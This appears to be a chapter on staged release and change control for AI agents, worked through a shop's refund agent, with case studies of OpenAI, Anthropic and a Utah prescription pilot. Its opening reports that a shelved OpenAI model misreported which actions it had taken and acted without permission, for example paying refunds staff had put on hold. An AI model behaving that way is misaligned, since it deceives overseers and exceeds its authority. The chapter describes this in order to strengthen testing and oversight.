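On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The Journal described the model as better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI had planned to launch it within days or weeks.

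Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. At the shop, the first fault could lead the agent to send an email confirming a refund that nobody had paid, and the second could lead it to make a payment that staff had told it to hold.

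If OpenAI's account is accurate, this release gate worked under pressure, and the company gave up a more capable product shortly before launch because of test results. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

Outsiders can verify that OpenAI announced the decision and didn't launch the model in October. They can't verify the test scores, the pass mark, whether OpenAI set the pass mark before testing, or whether other considerations contributed, such as cost or a better model nearing completion. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which leaves open whether OpenAI also applies an absolute limit. If a new model only had to be no worse than its predecessor, OpenAI could release it with any fault the predecessor had.

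One cancelled release also can't show how often the gate lets an unsafe model through. To estimate that, outsiders would need comparable results for the models OpenAI released and a record of the harm those models caused.

OpenAI has since given some outsiders more access. It announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors started after the Astra decision, but they may be able to check similar decisions in future.

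On the day of that decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the guidelines with the written dissent and the vetoes. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### What the law requires around release

Four laws set duties for companies that develop the most advanced models:

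| Law | Applies from | Who it covers | Main duties around release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for those that pose systemic risk | Keep technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
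| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
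| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to TensorFeed. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that New York has opened registration for the developers the act covers. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers.

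The three state laws don't cover the shop, because it rents its model and doesn't train any. If it serves customers in the EU, the AI Act requires the agent to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Ordinary consumer and privacy law also applies wherever the shop trades.

The provider could meet every duty in the table and still supply a model that misapplies the shop's returns policy, so its compliance is weak evidence of how well the model will handle refunds. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, deals with catastrophic and systemic risks.

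### Whether management standards only produce paperwork

Critics of management standards argue that they lead companies to produce documents instead of reducing risk. A practitioner writing in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk, and that completing the process can become almost as important as understanding its purpose. This is one person's experience, but Richard and colleagues similarly found that test results for agents can satisfy a process requirement without justifying conclusions about how the agents will behave in use.

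Research on software teams also supports the critics. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that surveyed teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, and their changes failed no less often. The surveys can't establish cause, since companies may impose more approvals on teams that already have problems. They also mostly concern routine changes, for which automated tests and review by a colleague may be enough, rather than decisions like the first release of an agent that can move money.

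Hospital studies suggest that how people use a document may matter as much as its content. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists under a government policy, and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, although the eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit.

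Direct evidence on AI is scarce. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and a certificate doesn't show whether a company's AI systems fail less often than before.

Many failures arguably come from poor accountability, which better tests won't fix. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. OpenAI's decision to restart its security tests in July, without acting on what another team had already seen, was partly a failure of accountability.

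The shop can test its approval process by having someone, with the owner's agreement, submit a case with a deliberate flaw, such as 500 clean refunds offered as proof that the 1 in 1,000 limit is met. If the approvers sign it, the shop needs to change how they review cases, and adding another form is unlikely to help.

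## Releasing in stages and controlling changes

Suppose the refund agent goes live with staff approving every refund. Soon a developer may shorten the prompt, the provider may offer a new model, or the shop may extend its returns period. Any of these can lead the agent to make different decisions, and the evidence for the release covered only the old version. The shop needs to know which version handled each request and to be able to try a change on a few customers before everyone gets it.

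### Versioning the whole configuration

For example, a colleague might edit the agent's prompt on Monday through a web form that keeps no history. When the agent starts refusing valid claims on Tuesday, the developers might wrongly suspect the model because the shop's code hasn't changed since Friday.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration, rather than just the model, as the unit to record and roll back, because a model may depend on a particular search index or way of preparing data. Ge and colleagues also include tools, permissions and approval policies in the configuration. For the refund agent, one configuration number should cover the dated model version, its settings, the prompt, the tool descriptions and limits, the policy documents and their search index, and the harness code. The harness records that number with every case. The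 number doesn't cover the agent's memory, which changes with each customer, so the shop saves a daily copy of it.

Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users, goes further and versions the parts of its prompts separately. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank assembles an agent from chosen versions of its instructions, procedures, reply templates and tool descriptions, which makes it easy to see how two agents differ. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues also write that changing one step of a procedure doesn't require retesting the entire prompt. This is less convincing, because a single line added to Claude Code's prompt unexpectedly hurt its coding quality in April 2026. Even when the parts are versioned separately, it is safer to test them together.

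### Automated tests and the shadow run

Continuous integration means merging changes into a shared version often and having a server test each one automatically. Prompt edits and new policy documents should go through the same system as code. The harness tests and regression tests take minutes, so they can run on every change. Runs with the real model cost more, so the shop might use 200 saved requests for each prompt edit and a larger set before a release. Two hundred requests are enough to detect a jump in wrong outcomes from 2% to 10%, which means about 20 failures instead of 4, but not a rise to 3%, which adds only two.

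The next stage is a shadow run. The new version receives a copy of each live email and works out what it would do, but the customer sees only the old version's reply. The new version's payment and email tools must be stand-ins that record each request without carrying it out.

The copy has to include the data as well as the email. If the old version refunds the kettle at 10:00 and the shadow looks up the order at 10:01, the shadow will find the refund and refuse a second one. The versions will appear to disagree even though both were right. The harness can avoid this by giving both versions the same saved lookup results, at least where they make the same lookups. A shadow run also roughly doubles the number of model calls, so it could use up the shop's quota during a busy week.

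Customers never receive the shadow version's emails, so shadow testing can't show whether they would find the new replies confusing or how the agent would handle their responses. Testing this requires real customers to use the new version.

### Working out how long a canary takes

A canary release gives a small share of traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that this may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but that a shadow run or human approval may suit an agent that changes records. The shop can combine a canary release with human approval. Staff must approve every refund the new version proposes, and the shop counts a bad proposal as a failure even if staff reject it. If the new version gets 10% of traffic, staff will review about 1,000 proposals a month,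 which takes about 50 hours.

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each email, to one version. Otherwise someone who writes twice could get two different answers. Both versions should run at the same time. If the shop compared this month's canary results with last month's results from the old version, a post-holiday rush of emails about broken gifts could look like a fault in the new version.

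Suppose the old version gets 2% of requests wrong and the shop wants to know if the new one gets 3% wrong, which would mean 200 more wrong outcomes a month. It chooses a 5% significance level, so two equally good versions will produce a false alarm one time in 20. It also chooses 80% power, so a real rise to 3% will be detected four times in five. The number of canary requests needed is approximately:

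n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate, p₂ is the new one, and *k* is the number of old-version requests for each canary request. With equal groups, *k* is 1 and *n* is about 3,800. With a 10% canary, *k* is 9 and *n* is about 2,450. Fewer canary requests are needed in that case because the old version's rate is known more precisely, but they arrive much more slowly:

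| New failure rate | Equal groups: requests in each | Time | 10% canary: canary requests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,800 | 11–12 days | 2,450 | 37 days |
| 5% | 590 | 2 days | 430 | 6–7 days |
| 10% | 130 | Under a day | 110 | 2 days |

So a small canary catches disasters well but is poor at detecting modest declines. If the new version does fail 3% of the time, the five-week canary causes about 25 extra wrong outcomes, while the equal split causes about 38 but finishes more than three weeks sooner. A sensible plan for the shop is to send the new version 10% of traffic for two or three days to catch severe failures, then half for two weeks, and then all of it.

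These times assume that the shop knows whether every request ended well, but it would have to review the requests to find out. At three minutes a request, reviewing both equal groups would take 380 hours. The 10% design would take over 1,200 hours, because it also relies on about 22,000 old-version requests. Staff already look at each proposed refund, which covers part of this work.

A shadow run is much quicker for the failures it can detect, because both versions handle the same requests. Suppose the new version gets 1.5% of requests wrong that the old one got right, and fixes 0.5% that the old one got wrong. The failure rate again rises from 2% to 3%, but about 1,570 requests are enough to detect it, less than three days of traffic. Staff can also skip most cases where the versions agree, since a mistake they share doesn't affect the comparison. The shop should therefore use the shadow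 run to look for modest declines and the canary mainly to find out how customers react.

Checking the canary's results every day makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests for a difference ten times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests, which some companies use for staged rollouts, set stricter thresholds for the early checks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods come from software judged on engagement or system measures, and that little formal research has examined their use on models whose inputs are shifting. The shop shouldn't assume that a copied rule such as "10% for a day" has been tested.

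### Rare severe failures

The limit is 1 bad refund in 1,000. To detect a doubling to 2 in 1,000, a 10% canary would need about 16,500 refunds, which would take more than 16 months. Even an equal split would take nearly five months.

Stopping at the first bad refund would also make the shop reject many acceptable versions, because a version exactly at the limit has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000 refunds. The response should depend on the cause. If the canary refunds the same kettle twice, a control outside the model has failed, and the shop should stop the canary at once. If the agent believed a convincing false claim, staff can count the failure, investigate it and let the canary continue.

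The canary provides almost no evidence about rarer failures, so a clean result doesn't justify raising the $200 limit. For those failures, the shop has to rely on the policy gate, fault injection, attack tests and limits on how much one mistake can cost, and it has to repeat the relevant tests for each new configuration.

### Rolling back

Rollback means returning to the previous configuration. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop. For the shop, the condition might be spending the error budget too quickly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers such as an abnormal distribution of tool calls. For example, a sudden fall in policy lookups per case would show up well before customers complained.

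Rolling back an ordinary website just sends visitors back to the old program. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) contrasts this with a robot, where engineers must restore the earlier version and then recheck the state of its policies. A refund agent has some of the same difficulty, because the effects of its actions, such as refunds already issued, remain after a rollback.

Suppose a new version handles 10% of traffic for ten days, a total of 667 customer requests, and fails on 3% of them, or about 20. Switching back to the old version takes a minute, but it doesn't recover an overpayment, unsend an email or tell a wrongly refused customer to write again. Staff have to find those cases by configuration number and correct each one. The new version's notes also remain in memory, where the old version will read them.

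Rollback can cause new failures too. Suppose the new version formats its idempotency keys differently. If the shop switches back while a refund is in progress, the old version resends the request with a key in the old format, and the payment provider treats it as new and pays again. The shop should rehearse the switch with refunds in progress and confirm that the model provider still offers the old model.

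A rollback shouldn't undo every part of a release. If the release included a longer returns period that the shop has already advertised, restoring last month's policy page would make the agent refuse refunds to people who are entitled to them. Security fixes should also stay in place. The team should mark such items in advance and test the old configuration with them included.

### What went wrong with Claude Code

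Changes can get past a careful company's checks, as happened at Anthropic in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the resulting problems to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a good trade. Users disagreed. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on April 7. The default is now high or above for every model.

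*Caching.* On March 26, Anthropic shipped the bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning. It got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers worked back from user reports and took over a week to confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on April 10.

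Anthropic then gave the faulty code to its own review tool. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. Anthropic is now giving the tool access to more repositories. The result is encouraging, but a test on code with a known bug doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise on good code.

The line added to the system prompt on April 16 told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final replies, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Anthropic now runs broad evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt, and has promised a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence.

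From March 26 to April 7, the effort setting and the caching bug were both active but affected different users, so the complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Huo and colleagues recommend linking each user report to the trajectory behind it. If the trajectory also included a configuration number, a team could check whether complaints clustered around one change.

A gradual rollout might not have caught the caching bug, because a canary that measured only short sessions would not have revealed it. For the refund agent, a long session is one where the customer replies the next day, so its canary has to run long enough to include such replies.

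### Comparison with the faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a similar account published earlier, in September 2025, describes faults in the servers that run its models. A routing error on August 5 sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was distributed raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

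| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the faults were | Servers that run the models | Claude Code's settings, code and prompt |
| Companies using the API | Affected | Not affected |
| What hid the faults | Noisy evaluations; the model often recovered from isolated errors; privacy rules limited access to conversations | Narrow evaluations; different internal builds; unrelated experiments |
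| First fault to last main fix | About six weeks | About seven weeks |
| Main remedies | More sensitive evaluations, run continuously on live systems | Broader evaluations of prompt changes, gradual rollouts, wider use of the public build |

Anthropic was already using canary groups in 2025, but they didn't reveal these faults. A canary can only reveal a fault that changes something the team measures, and it can still miss one that affects few requests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can raise a 2% failure rate to at most 2.8%, and the refund agent's five-week canary would miss an increase that small more than a third of the time.

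In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. The 2025 remedies concerned the servers, and the next faults arose in the product built on top of them. Few companies publish accounts this detailed, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is worse at this than its competitors. The 2025 faults matter more for the shop, because it reaches its model through an API and can't see the provider's servers.

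### Loosening human review in Utah

A staged release can also control how much an AI system does alone. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. It can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan to release its system in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Moving to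 the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The accounts don't match exactly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly sampling in the third. In both accounts, prescriptions are reviewed before they are issued in the first stage and afterward in the second, and only a sample is reviewed in the third.

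The plan sets conditions in advance and lets an outside party refuse the next step, which many software rollouts don't do. Its samples are small, though. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, that rules out only rates above about 3%, and with 500 patients the limit would be 0.6%. Ninety-five agreements in 100 are consistent with a true agreement rate of about 90%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision was right, and the company had already reported over 96% agreement before the pilot. These gates are defensible for acne cream because the treatments are well understood and low in risk, but passing them would be weak evidence if the drug could kill.

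Utah's earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, covers renewals of nearly 200 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a review period of 250 cases before the system decides alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase when its first five months of results came out. A stage should end when the evidence is good enough, so a long first phase is not a sign of failure.

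The shop could loosen its approvals in a similar order. At first, staff approve every refund. Then the agent pays small refunds itself and staff check them the same day. Later, staff check only a sample. Because the shop can't reliably recover money after paying it out, it should move to the later stages only for amounts it can afford to lose.

### The objection that staged release tests on users

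A canary release exposes some people to a system before its makers are sure it works, often without telling them. Associations of physicians and pharmacists objected on principle to Utah's renewal pilot, saying that AI "should NOT be making care decisions", according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

People usually defend canary releases by saying that releasing to everyone at once also tests the system on users, and on more of them. This is true, but a company can also decide not to release. That has downsides too. Stanford HAI points to patients who can't easily reach or afford a physician, and a shop that keeps its old system may keep making its old mistakes. Users in the canary group can still object that they bear a risk so that later customers don't have to.

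The case for consent and prior approval is much stronger when the harm may be permanent. A customer wrongly refused $64 can get the money and an apology next week, but a patient injured by a drug may never recover. Utah's pilot asks patients for informed consent, and the state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. But Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device.

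*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) borrows from clinical trials and recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses, followed by limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed beforehand. The shop can easily follow the same order. It should find as many problems as it can in the shadow run, keep emails about injuries out of the canary, offer an easy way to reach a person, and repay anyone the new version treated wrongly. If it skips easy tests because the bugs will show up in the canary anyway, the objection is right.

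### When the supplier changes the model

The shop controls its own releases, but the provider can change the model, or the servers behind it, without an announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, recorded these values for the first token of the reply, and compared each day's averages with the next day's. The values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only large, unusual shifts.

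For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which providers offer particular models) and found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers they contacted, replied that they couldn't share details. Since no provider confirmed a change, 37 is an estimate, and the strict threshold may have excluded smaller changes.

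Checking an endpoint every hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the values the method needs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test that uses only the model's output.

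An alert doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters for refunds, so it should trigger a run of the shop's saved test requests, and staff approval if the results are worse. The checks could also miss a fault that affects only a few servers. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as in August 2025, 24 checks a day would hit the fault about once every five days.

Customers can also look for changes in behaviour. During the Claude Code problems, the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The post-mortem didn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms matched closely. A similar check of the refund agent's logs could measure how often the agent reads the policy before deciding.

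An announced model upgrade needs to go through the whole pipeline, even if the new model is better. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data before replying, because the prompt had no explicit instruction to do so. Adding one fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better on most of the bank's tests and with customers. Gupta and colleagues found more generally that versions with fewer failures in offline tests had higher customer satisfaction after release, which supports testing before the canary. The shop can't rely on satisfaction alone, though, because it won't reveal overpayments.
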